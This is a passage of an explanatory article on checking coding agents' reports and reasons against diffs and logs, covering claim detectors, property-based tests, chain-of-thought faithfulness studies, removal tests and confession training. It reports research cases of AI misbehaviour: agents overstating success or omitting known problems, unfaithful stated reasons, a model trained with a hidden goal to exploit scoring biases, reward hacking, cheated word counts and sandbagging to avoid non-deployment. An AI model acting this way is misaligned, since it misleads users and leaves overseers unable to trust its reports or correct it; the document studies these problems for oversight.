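| Caught, out of 484 unsupported claims | 421 (87.0%) | 289 (59.7%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 supported claims | 42 (2.2%) | 78 (4.2%) |
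| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.7% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", where more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while asking the simple question turned up nothing clearly wrong. But FaithDetector could also be too strict. When an agent claimed that installing packages had created a certain file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although a successful installation normally creates it.

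The comparison doesn't show whether the categories caused the difference in results, because the two methods also differed in other ways, such as the form of the answer. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Even if the figures are right, 90.9% describes a set in which a fifth of the claims were unsupported, and other sets contain far fewer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looked at agents that had declared their work verified, and checked whether they had run a relevant test after the last change to the code. The declaration was unsupported in 22 of 510 complete runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another, or about 4% and 6%. (An AI assistant made these judgements, so they are less reliable than independent human labels.)

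When errors are rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false. Let *p* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alarms that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With FaithDetector's rates of *r* = 0.8698 and *f* = 0.0224, a batch of 1,000 claims would turn out as follows:

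| Unsupported claims in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 (about the rate in the test) | 178 | 27 | 18 | 91% |
| 50 | 43 | 7 | 21 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 22 | 28% |

This calculation assumes that *r* and *f* stay the same when unsupported claims become rarer, which may not be true. If a better agent stops making obvious errors, the remaining ones may be harder to catch, and *r* would fall.

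If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the detector still helps a human reviewer, who examines about 64 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 and misses about 7 unsupported ones. But a program that automatically rejected every flagged report would be acting on a supported claim about a third of the time.

A team without logs can ask a model to compare each commit message with its diff. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tested six open models on accurate commit messages and on versions that the researchers had altered to be wrong. Reasoning step by step led the models to raise fewer false alarms but miss more mismatches. Showing them neighbouring lines of code helped the larger models but sometimes made the smaller ones do worse.

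An agent's report can omit a problem even if every claim in it is true, so a detector that starts from those claims can't find what the agent left out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an agent that worked out, while working on its task, that its change could cause a server error for projects with a certain kind of custom user class. Its analysis is in the log, but its reports to the user didn't mention the conditions that would trigger the error.

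### Why similar wording proves little

Measuring how similar a description is to its diff would take much less work. A program turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the simplest version, the numbers count how often each word occurs.

The diff for the export contains the words "select", "from" and "accounts" twice each, and "where", "status" and "active" once each. Here are two possible descriptions:

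- "Exports all accounts, whatever their status." This is false. It shares "accounts" and "status" with the diff, and its similarity is 3 / (√15 × √6), or about 0.32.
- "Leaves out dormant customers." This is true. It shares no words with the diff, so its similarity is 0.

More advanced methods use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. Embeddings can match "dormant customers" with inactive accounts, but a true statement and its opposite can have very similar embeddings because they are about the same subject.

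Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, measured the similarity between descriptions and diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. With the embedding model CodeBERT, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, and the middle half of the agents' scores lay between 0.91 and 0.96. With a method based on shared words, the averages were 0.12 and 0.10. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their code, but they report no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, so the 0.94 average may reflect little more than the fact that both texts are about software.

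Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model against their hand-labelled pull requests. Only 8.3% of the descriptions it flagged as misaligned actually were. About 7% of all the labelled descriptions were misaligned, so a reviewer could have done almost as well by picking pull requests at random.

Comparing one of the agent's texts with another is even less informative. Pham and Ghaleb's pull-request scores measure how well an agent's description matches its own commit messages. An agent that wrote "the exported data is identical" in both places would score very well, whether or not that was true. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not fully capture factual correctness.

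Two texts can also agree despite a low similarity score. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives an example where a human reviewer and Codex raised the same concern about the same line of code, but their comments scored low on all the similarity measures because the wording was different. The benchmark therefore uses tests to check whether a review has identified the problem.

### Turning claims into tests

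Tests can also check a rationale, provided that someone can express the claim as something a program can run. "The exported data is identical" means that the old and new queries return the same accounts whatever the database contains. A *property-based test* checks a general statement like this by generating many different inputs and looking for one that breaks it. In Python, using a testing library called Hypothesis, the test could look like this:

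```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.sampled_from(["active", "inactive"])))
def test_export_is_unchanged(statuses):
    accounts = make_accounts(statuses)
    assert new_export(accounts) == old_export(accounts)
```

Here `make_accounts` creates one account for each status, and the last line compares the two exports. Unlike the project's existing tests, this one includes inactive accounts, so it will fail. Hypothesis will then reduce the failure to the simplest case it can find, a database with a single inactive account. The reviewer gets a concrete example without having to understand the query.

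*AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) has a model write such tests from bug reports. The model first lists several inputs that should trigger the bug, with the expected and actual results. It then writes a property-based test that covers them all and runs it on the faulty program. If an input fails for an unrelated reason, or doesn't fail at all, the model revises the test until every input triggers the reported bug.

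The system also generates conditions on the program's internal state, such as "the bug occurs when the variable `step` is empty at this line". The test and these conditions together explain the bug, and the explanation can be checked automatically by running them.

AutoCodeSherpa produced a test for 433 of 500 bugs, and 73.4% of those tests correctly described both the triggering inputs and the faulty result. Only 51.6% of the model's first drafts were correct, so the revisions helped a lot. It cost about a dollar per bug in the two projects for which Kang and colleagues give figures.

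They then ran the tests on 396 patches by another coding agent. The tests rejected 105 of the 245 wrong patches and 19 of the 151 correct ones. About 85% of the rejected patches were wrong, so a failed test was strong evidence that a patch was wrong. Passing was only weak evidence that a patch was correct, because 48.5% of the patches that passed were correct, compared with 38% of all the patches.

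Kang and colleagues examined why 140 wrong patches had passed. For 53 of them, the test only checked that the program no longer raised an error, not that its output was right. For another 51, the bug report didn't fully describe the correct behaviour. In the remaining 36 cases, the developers' own fix went beyond the bug report, so the patch may have done everything the report asked for.

AutoCodeSherpa's tests come from the user's bug report, not from the agent's account of its work. Two other systems start from the text of the pull request. *PatchGuru* (2026) turns the title, description and discussion into statements that a program can check. If a check fails, a model assesses whether the code or the check is wrong. *Testora* (2025) looks for differences in behaviour between the old and new code and compares them with the change described in the pull request. If a difference doesn't fit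 the description, Testora returns a test that demonstrates it, with an explanation.

Both systems assume the pull request's stated purpose is correct, so reviewers still need to compare the change with what the user asked for. If the agent had written "Restrict the export to active accounts" in the pull request, the missing accounts would match the description, and Testora would probably classify the change as intended.

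Reviewers need an experiment, rather than a pass-or-fail test, to check some explanations. Suppose the agent claims that inactive accounts slowed the export. A shorter run time without them doesn't establish this, because removing any large group of accounts might have the same effect. A reviewer could remove an equal number of active accounts instead and compare the times. A person has to judge whether the recipients need the inactive accounts, because no test of the program can show this.

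### Checking a record claim by claim

The following procedure combines these methods. A reviewer can follow it by hand for an important change, or let a model do steps 2 to 6 and check the results.

1. Start with a quick screen. Confirm that the diff isn't empty, that the description isn't a leftover template, and that every kind of file it mentions appears in the diff.
2. Split the rationale and the work report into single claims. Keep the agent's wording, because "should start" and "starts" need different evidence.
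3. Put the claims in order of importance. A claim that a fix is live on the server may decide what the team does next, whereas a wrong count of to-do items usually won't.
4. Find the evidence for each claim, using the table below. This is quicker if the record points to log steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a system that links each claim to the tool result behind it while the agent is writing.
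5. Confirm that the evidence applies. It must concern the right file, service and version, and any test must have run after the last edit that could affect it. Look at the full output, because the agent may have filtered it.
6. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not established. If a claim is not established, run the missing test or reduce the claim to what the evidence shows.
7. Work backwards from the diff and the log. Look for altered lines, failed commands and warnings that no claim mentions.

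The table adapts the questions that Yang and colleagues suggest for each of their categories:

| Type of claim | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The work succeeded | Which results has the agent shown, and under what conditions? | The request, the tests and the conditions they covered |
| The agent did or saw something | What does the log show, including any errors? | The command and its full output |
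| A result belongs to a particular file or version | Is it the same file, and the same version? | The commit, the pull request and the version now running |
| Something caused a problem | What rules out the other possible causes? | An experiment that changes one thing at a time |

Suppose the agent's report on the export reads, "Rewrote the account query. Run time falls from 94 to 31 minutes; all tests pass. The exported data is identical." Steps 2 to 6 give these results:

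| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Rewrote the account query" | The diff shows one new condition | Supported, but vague |
| "Run time falls from 94 to 31 minutes" | The log shows one timed run after the edit | Supported for one run |
| "all tests pass" | The log shows a full test run after the edit | Supported, although the sample data has no inactive accounts |
| "The exported data is identical" | The diff shows a filter, and the log shows no comparison of the exports | Contradicted |

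In step 7, the reviewer finds that no claim mentions the filter. The agent should correct the report without withdrawing the parts that were true:

```
Restricted the account query to active accounts.
The export no longer contains inactive accounts.
One timed run took 31 minutes, down from 94.
All tests pass, but their sample data has no inactive accounts.
```

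## How far the stated reasons reflect the model's actual process

A rationale can match the diff and the log without showing why the model made the change. In variant three of the export example, the agent cited data-retention notes it had opened, but it might have added the same filter without them.

The gap exists because an LLM generates a rationale the same way it generates any other text, one token at a time, with a new computation over everything in its context for each token. One series of computations produced the line `WHERE status = 'active'`, and a later series produced the sentence about the retention notes. The later series can draw on the earlier one, because the network can use values it computed for previous tokens, but nothing guarantees that it does. Training rewards explanations that suit the change, and citing the project's own notes suits this change well whether or not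 the notes influenced it.

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how these influenced one another. One path estimated the sum, while a parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

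That explanation is consistent with the question and the answer, but it describes a procedure that the tracing didn't find. The researchers think a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a different process. The same could be true of commit messages, since a model has been trained on a huge number of them and can imitate a good reason.

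### Reasons written before the edit and after it

Reasoning text can influence what a model does next, as the experiment with the locked log file showed. An explanation written after the edit can't have influenced it, although it may still give the real reason. For example, the sentence "The recipients only use active accounts" may have led the agent to add the filter if the agent wrote it before editing the query, but in the commit message it can at best explain why the agent added the filter.

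However, the reasoning a model writes doesn't always affect its final answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning text short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect of these changes on the final answer varied substantially from task to task. The model sometimes used the written reasoning to work out its answer, but in other cases the text made little difference.

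Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for coding agents in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They collected 400 runs by four open models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks. They then used an LLM to extract every statement in the reasoning text that could be checked against the task, the original code or the documentation. The average run contained 191 such statements, and at least 9.6% of them were false across all runs. In one failed run, the agent wrote that the existing code handled every e-mail field in a numbered series, but it handled only the first two.

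The runs produced 188 incorrect patches. Wang and colleagues traced the defects by hand and linked 127 of these patches to false statements. To test a link, they replayed the run and corrected the false statement just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then fixed the defect in 89.0% of cases.

This suggests that stated beliefs drive many edits. But the correction also gives the agent a true fact about the place where its patch is wrong, which might help it repair the defect whatever the cause. The replay therefore shows that the agent responds to the corrected statement, but not necessarily that the original statement produced the defect.

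Most of the false statements did no damage. They also occurred in 96.7% of the successful runs, and only about one in 26 of the false statements in the failed runs was linked to a defect. So a reviewer who finds a false belief in the reasoning text can't assume that the edit depends on it. If a reviewer can check only some statements, those about code deserve priority. About 14% of the statements about how the existing code behaves or whether a fix would work were false, compared with 5.5% of the statements about what the task required.

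When a model explains an edit afterward, it matters whether the model knows more about its own process than someone reading the log does. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They gave four open models their own reasoning on a problem, altered it half the time, and asked whether anyone had changed it.

The models were only slightly better than a coin toss at spotting changes in their own reasoning, and often no better, even though the prompt warned them about possible changes. In some cases, the researchers had deleted the whole second half of the text or replaced all of it with another model's. The models were about as good at spotting changes in other models' reasoning. When told that someone had deleted or paraphrased a step, they located the change only a few percent of the time. They located an inserted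 step unrelated to the problem in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but an outside reader would notice such a step too.

A model that can't tell its own reasoning from text substituted for it is probably reconstructing its reasons from the text in its context, much as a reviewer would. This is only an inference, because recognising edited reasoning and reporting a cause are different skills. Napa and colleagues also couldn't test the leading commercial models, because their providers don't let outsiders insert reasoning text.

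Some evidence suggests that models can detect what happens inside them. Napa and colleagues cite Lindsey (2026), in which models detected concepts that researchers had injected into their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. But a model's report of an injected concept is much easier to verify, and perhaps easier for the model to produce, than a report of which of two reasons led to a filter.

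### What models leave out when a hint changes their answer

Researchers have mostly studied one kind of failure, in which the model doesn't mention something that influenced its answer. They plant a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They wrote similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning text didn't mention it. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this result rules out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

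Those models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training by inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the length of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

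Young then tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential and checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged it. One kind of hint only changed the order of the options, and the table shows the other five. Young judged the texts first with Claude Sonnet 4 and then with a method that searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

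| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
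| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The two methods differ most when the professor's opinion is involved. A text that contains "the professor believes the answer is B" passes the keyword search. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion, and often decided that it didn't. A model can mention the professor, present a derivation that looks independent, and arrive at the professor's answer. Similarly, a commit message can mention the data-retention notes without giving them as the reason for the filter. A reviewer should look for the word "because" and, if it is missing, ask for the reason.

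Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for part of that gap. These rates depend so much on the model, the hint and the judge that none can serve as a general estimate of how often stated reasons are incomplete.

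Rationale records also usually come from the model's final output, which can omit things its reasoning text mentions. Young searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning text and in the answer shown to the user. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know. Alternatively, many answers may have been too short to mention a hint, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons. Either way, an influence that appears in the reasoning text can easily be missing from what the user sees. A team that wants such influences recorded has to ask the model to state them, and should keep the reasoning text if the provider supplies it.

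Models may also be less likely to mention an influence that seems harmless. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most influences on a coding agent, such as a nearby function it imitates or a time limit it tries to meet, seem harmless. If the puzzle result carries over to coding, a record will omit these influences most often.

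The results of the hint tests may not carry over to the reasons a model records for its changes. The tests use questions with one short answer, and Young warns that code generation may give different results. The hints are also artificial, although Young cites Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary prompts too.

Hint tests detect causes that the model didn't state, whereas variant three is about stated reasons that weren't causes. The two problems often occur together. If the time limit led to the filter and the record cites only the notes, the record omits the real reason and gives one that had no effect. But a model could acknowledge every hint and still add reasons that had no effect, and a hint test wouldn't detect them.

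### When the model needs to reason in writing

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that this makes the results look worse than they are. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating reasoning text as a scratchpad for work that the model can't do without writing it down. The text should then be most informative when the model needs it.

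To test this, METR first reproduced Anthropic's earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then made the clues harder. One simple clue was grading code that accepted only the answer "A". One harder clue was an invented git commit whose message gave the expected answer as the length of a placeholder sentence plus 4,002. METR measured how often the model could decipher each clue without writing any reasoning. If it almost never could, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

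METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so lucky guesses were unlikely. It used problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then gave the right answer with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with 131 clues of varying difficulty.

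METR's results depended on how strictly it judged the reasoning text. The strict standard required the text to acknowledge the clue, and the models often failed to do so even with hard clues. The looser standard required only that the text show the main steps from the clue to the answer. In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the looser standard, and it suspects that those may have been labelling errors.

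A model's written reasoning can include the whole calculation and still give a false source for it. METR illustrates this with an invented example in which a clue says the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that in a dream it saw it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. A coding agent's log could have the same defect. The reasoning text might contain a sound estimate of how much time the filter saves, while the record attributes the filter to the retention notes. The reviewer could rightly trust the estimate and still be wrong about why the agent added the filter.

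METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge from the reasoning text whether the solver had used a clue. METR did not give o3 the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on the simplest clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge.

These figures are impressive, but the detector had an easier job than a reviewer of variant three. Solving a hard mathematics problem looks very different from deciphering a strange e-mail, whereas an agent that follows the notes and an agent in a hurry could write almost the same things about the same query. METR also needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention clues more often.

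METR's result suggests that an agent's written reasoning is more likely to reveal how it made a large code change than a small one. An agent can hardly coordinate a change across forty files without writing down some of what it is doing, so its reasoning text should reveal most of the important steps. But adding `WHERE status = 'active'` takes only a few tokens, and a model could choose it without any written reasoning. A missing reason should therefore worry a reviewer most when a small edit has large consequences.

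The reasoning text of newer models may be less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

### Looking for reasons in the model's internal activity

One such technique looks for the reason in the model's activations. The researchers who traced the addition example also did this for stated reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku problems that involved either the square root of 0.64, which it can work out, or the cosine of 23,423, which it can't. For the square root, the internal steps matched the written ones. For the cosine, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing found no sign of a real calculation.

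In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be 0.8 to match the user's answer. The tracing showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, but its written steps presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. The researchers checked this by suppressing the features involved, which made 0.8 less likely. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. Any user could do this second check, because it needs no access to the model's internals.

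Internal evidence can also reveal a reason for a model's behavior that its explanations never mention. The same researchers studied a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and not to disclose that it did so. For example, it often ended poems with an unrequested verse about the poem itself. The researchers found a feature that represented the scoring biases. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.

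This comes closer to finding the real reason for an output than any of the text-based tests. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so they knew what to look for. They chose examples in which the tracing worked, and acknowledge that in many other cases it didn't produce a satisfactory explanation. Even when it works, it reveals only some of the mechanisms involved. In the cosine example, it didn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

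The method also requires the model's internal values, which providers of commercial models don't give to customers. A team that uses such a model has to test its reasons using only its inputs and outputs.

### A removal test for one change

The most practical outside test is the comparison introduced with variant three, between repeated runs with the notes and repeated runs without them. Its result is a difference of two probabilities:

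effect = P(filter | notes present) − P(filter | notes removed)

P is the probability that the agent makes the edit under the given condition, which the team estimates as the share of runs that contain the edit. An effect near 1 means the agent almost always adds the filter with the notes and almost never without them. An effect near 0 means removing the notes makes little difference, and a negative effect means the notes make the agent less likely to add the filter.

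To run the test:

1. Restore the project and the request to their state before the edit, and use the same model version and settings.
2. Decide in advance what counts as the same edit. "The export omits inactive accounts" is better than the exact line of code, because the agent could write the filter in several ways.
3. Run the task repeatedly with the notes in place. The original run isn't enough, since the agent might add the filter in only some runs.
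4. Take the advice out of the notes, along with any copies or summaries of it in other files, and run the task the same number of times.
5. Subtract the second share from the first.

With an open model, a team can save time by restarting just before the edit instead of from the beginning. It then also has to delete any sentences in which the agent had already summarised the notes, or the advice will still be in the context. The model probably won't notice, since models in early trials by Napa and colleagues detected changed reasoning no better than chance when given no warning. But Napa and colleagues also cite informal experiments in which models were more likely to notice edits that affected a decision, so a full rerun is safer.

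Suppose the agent adds the filter in 18 of 20 runs with the notes and in 17 of 20 without them. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The notes may have hardly mattered, but the result leaves other possibilities open.

Twenty runs under each condition are enough to detect only large effects. A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect extends from about −0.17 to 0.27, so the notes might make the filter considerably more likely or somewhat less likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 85%, the team would need nearly 700 runs under each condition. If the filter had appeared in 6 of the 20 runs without the notes, the effect would have been 0.60, and 20 runs would have been enough to conclude that the notes mattered.

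The notes and the deadline may also each have been sufficient, and then removing only the notes changes nothing. The team can test for this by varying both. The deadline is the reason the agent opens the query in the first place, so the version without it needs some other task in the same place, such as "Tidy up the account query." Here is one possible set of results, in runs with the filter out of 20:

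| | With the deadline | Without the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| With the notes | 18 | 16 |
| Without the notes | 17 | 1 |

In this case, either the notes or the deadline alone is enough to make the agent add the filter. A record that cites only the notes is incomplete, but the reason it gives can affect what the agent does. If the top right number were 2 instead of 16, the notes alone would have almost no effect, and the record would probably be citing a reason that didn't influence the change.

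*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also looks for what is sufficient. To explain one token of generated code, the program starts with an empty context. It adds the input token that most raises the probability of the original prediction, then the next most helpful one, until the model makes that prediction again. The added tokens are a small set sufficient for the prediction.

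With a small code-completion model, these sets contained indentation and punctuation far more often than tokens that carry the program's logic. Khati and colleagues also compared the sets with the explanations that 37 participants gave for the same kind of predictions. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for a second model that wrote tests. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a large one may depend on more meaningful parts of its input. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model's reason by whether a programmer would have had the same one.

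A large effect in the removal test can mislead too. Suppose the retention notes mention that the accounts table has a `status` column. That mention could give the agent the idea for the filter even if the advice about dormant customers had no influence. To check, the team can leave the mention in place but reverse the advice, so that the notes recommend exporting every account. If the filter keeps appearing, the advice probably wasn't the reason.

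The test also measures what the agent tends to do, while the team wants to explain one particular run. The agent added the filter in 18 of 20 runs with the notes and in 6 of 20 without them. If the notes never discourage the filter, the share of filters that depended on the notes is (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90, or two thirds. The agent would have added the other third anyway, and the results don't show which group the original run belongs to.

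An unchanged result also doesn't prove that the agent disregarded the notes. It may have considered them and decided that they didn't matter. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading cue, and that many models didn't mention the cue in those cases. When the answer stays the same and the reasoning text doesn't mention the cue, the cue may have had no effect, or the model may have weighed and rejected it.

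Forty runs also cost about forty times as much as the original job. That is worth paying when a team is about to act on the stated reason, for instance by rewriting its retention notes so that the filter doesn't come back. For that decision, the test is useful despite its limits, because the runs without the notes try out the planned fix. If 17 of those 20 runs still lose the inactive accounts, rewriting the notes won't solve the problem, whatever the agent's real reason was, and the team should test the deadline next.

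## Training models to report their reasons and shortcomings accurately

Rerunning a job forty times to test one stated reason takes too much compute for everyday use. Having models give accurate accounts in the first place would take less. Training can make them more likely to do so, but it can also teach them to hide problems.

### How training can reward a false account

Coding models learn much of their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The grader can be a set of tests, another model, or both.

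Suppose a grading model reads the agent's report on the nightly export before scoring the job. If the agent writes "The export loses inactive accounts", it draws attention to its mistake and loses points. If it writes "The exported data is identical", the grader may overlook the filter and give full marks. Training on many such jobs is likely to make the agent prefer the second sentence, even though nobody intended that.

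Yang and colleagues cite a similar case from practice. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a related fault, in which developers who calculate the reward from a logged summary can end up rewarding work the agent never did.

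Recent models still give misleading accounts of their work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, but Zvi also reports that in the company's own evaluations, that model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Neither result shows which rewards were responsible.

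### A separate report with its own reward

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a remedy in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. A follow-up by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explains the reasoning and adds some results. The training works like this:

1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
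2. A further message asks the model for a *confession*, a report on its own answer.
3. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met and explains whether it met each one. It then lists any uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls.
4. A judging model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. This sounds perverse, but it removes the reason to lie. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task where an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Suppose also that a false confession fools its judge half the time and that the judge accepts an honest one 90% of the time (the last figure is invented):

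| What the model does | Expected reward for the answer | Expected reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports honestly | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.50 | 0.90 |

An agent earns more reward by admitting a cheat than by denying it, even though the judge is easy to fool, as long as honest confessions convince the judge more often than lies do. Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to be more convincing because a judge can easily verify a specific admission. If the agent confesses that its filter drops inactive accounts, for example, the judge only has to check one line of code.

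The same argument is weaker when the agent reports no problems, because the judge then has to search the whole change for one, which is as hard as grading the work. An agent that can predict which faults the judge would miss could benefit from denying them.

The table also shows that cheating is still rewarded more than trying honestly. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour after it happens and don't prevent it.

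The OpenAI team tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In the published example, translated into English, the opening sentence is labeled 12 but has 11 words. The judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers as training went on. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model's confession for the letter reported that it had missed the word counts.

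This is encouraging, but word counts suit the method unusually well because even a weak judge can confirm a miscount once the model has pointed it out. A claim such as "The recipients do not need inactive accounts" would be much harder to verify.

### Which mismatches a confession can expose

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. Another model sorted the confessions into five categories. For the export, these might look as follows:

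| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Admits the fault and marks an objective as failed because of it | "The data must stay unchanged: not met, because the filter drops inactive accounts" |
| Mentions the fault elsewhere | Lists the filter under uncertainties but marks every objective as met |
| Is unsure | "The filter may have changed the data" |
| Doesn't mention it | Discusses only the run time |
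| Denies it | "The exported data is identical" |

When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit it in its confession. Most of this gain came from confessions that would otherwise have been unsure, so training may have taught models to commit to an admission more than to stop lying. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because its confessions rarely reported a fault even before training.

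Confessions should work best for request mismatches, since they begin with a list of what the user wanted. In variant one, that list would include "The data must stay unchanged", and the agent would have to mark it as met or not met. A confession can also expose a change mismatch if the objectives include describing the work accurately. The agent in variant two could then report that its record left out the filter. Without that objective, the omission might never come up. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

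The results were different for process mismatches. One test looked for *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Here the trained model seemed to confess less often than the untrained one. When the researchers read the confessions, they found mostly borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. These confessions left out the motive, which is the information the reviewer lacks in variant three.

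Barak and colleagues gave monitoring models a model's confession, its reasoning text, or both. The monitors' tasks included detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, they did worse with the confession than with the reasoning text. But confessions can also work for models that write no reasoning text.

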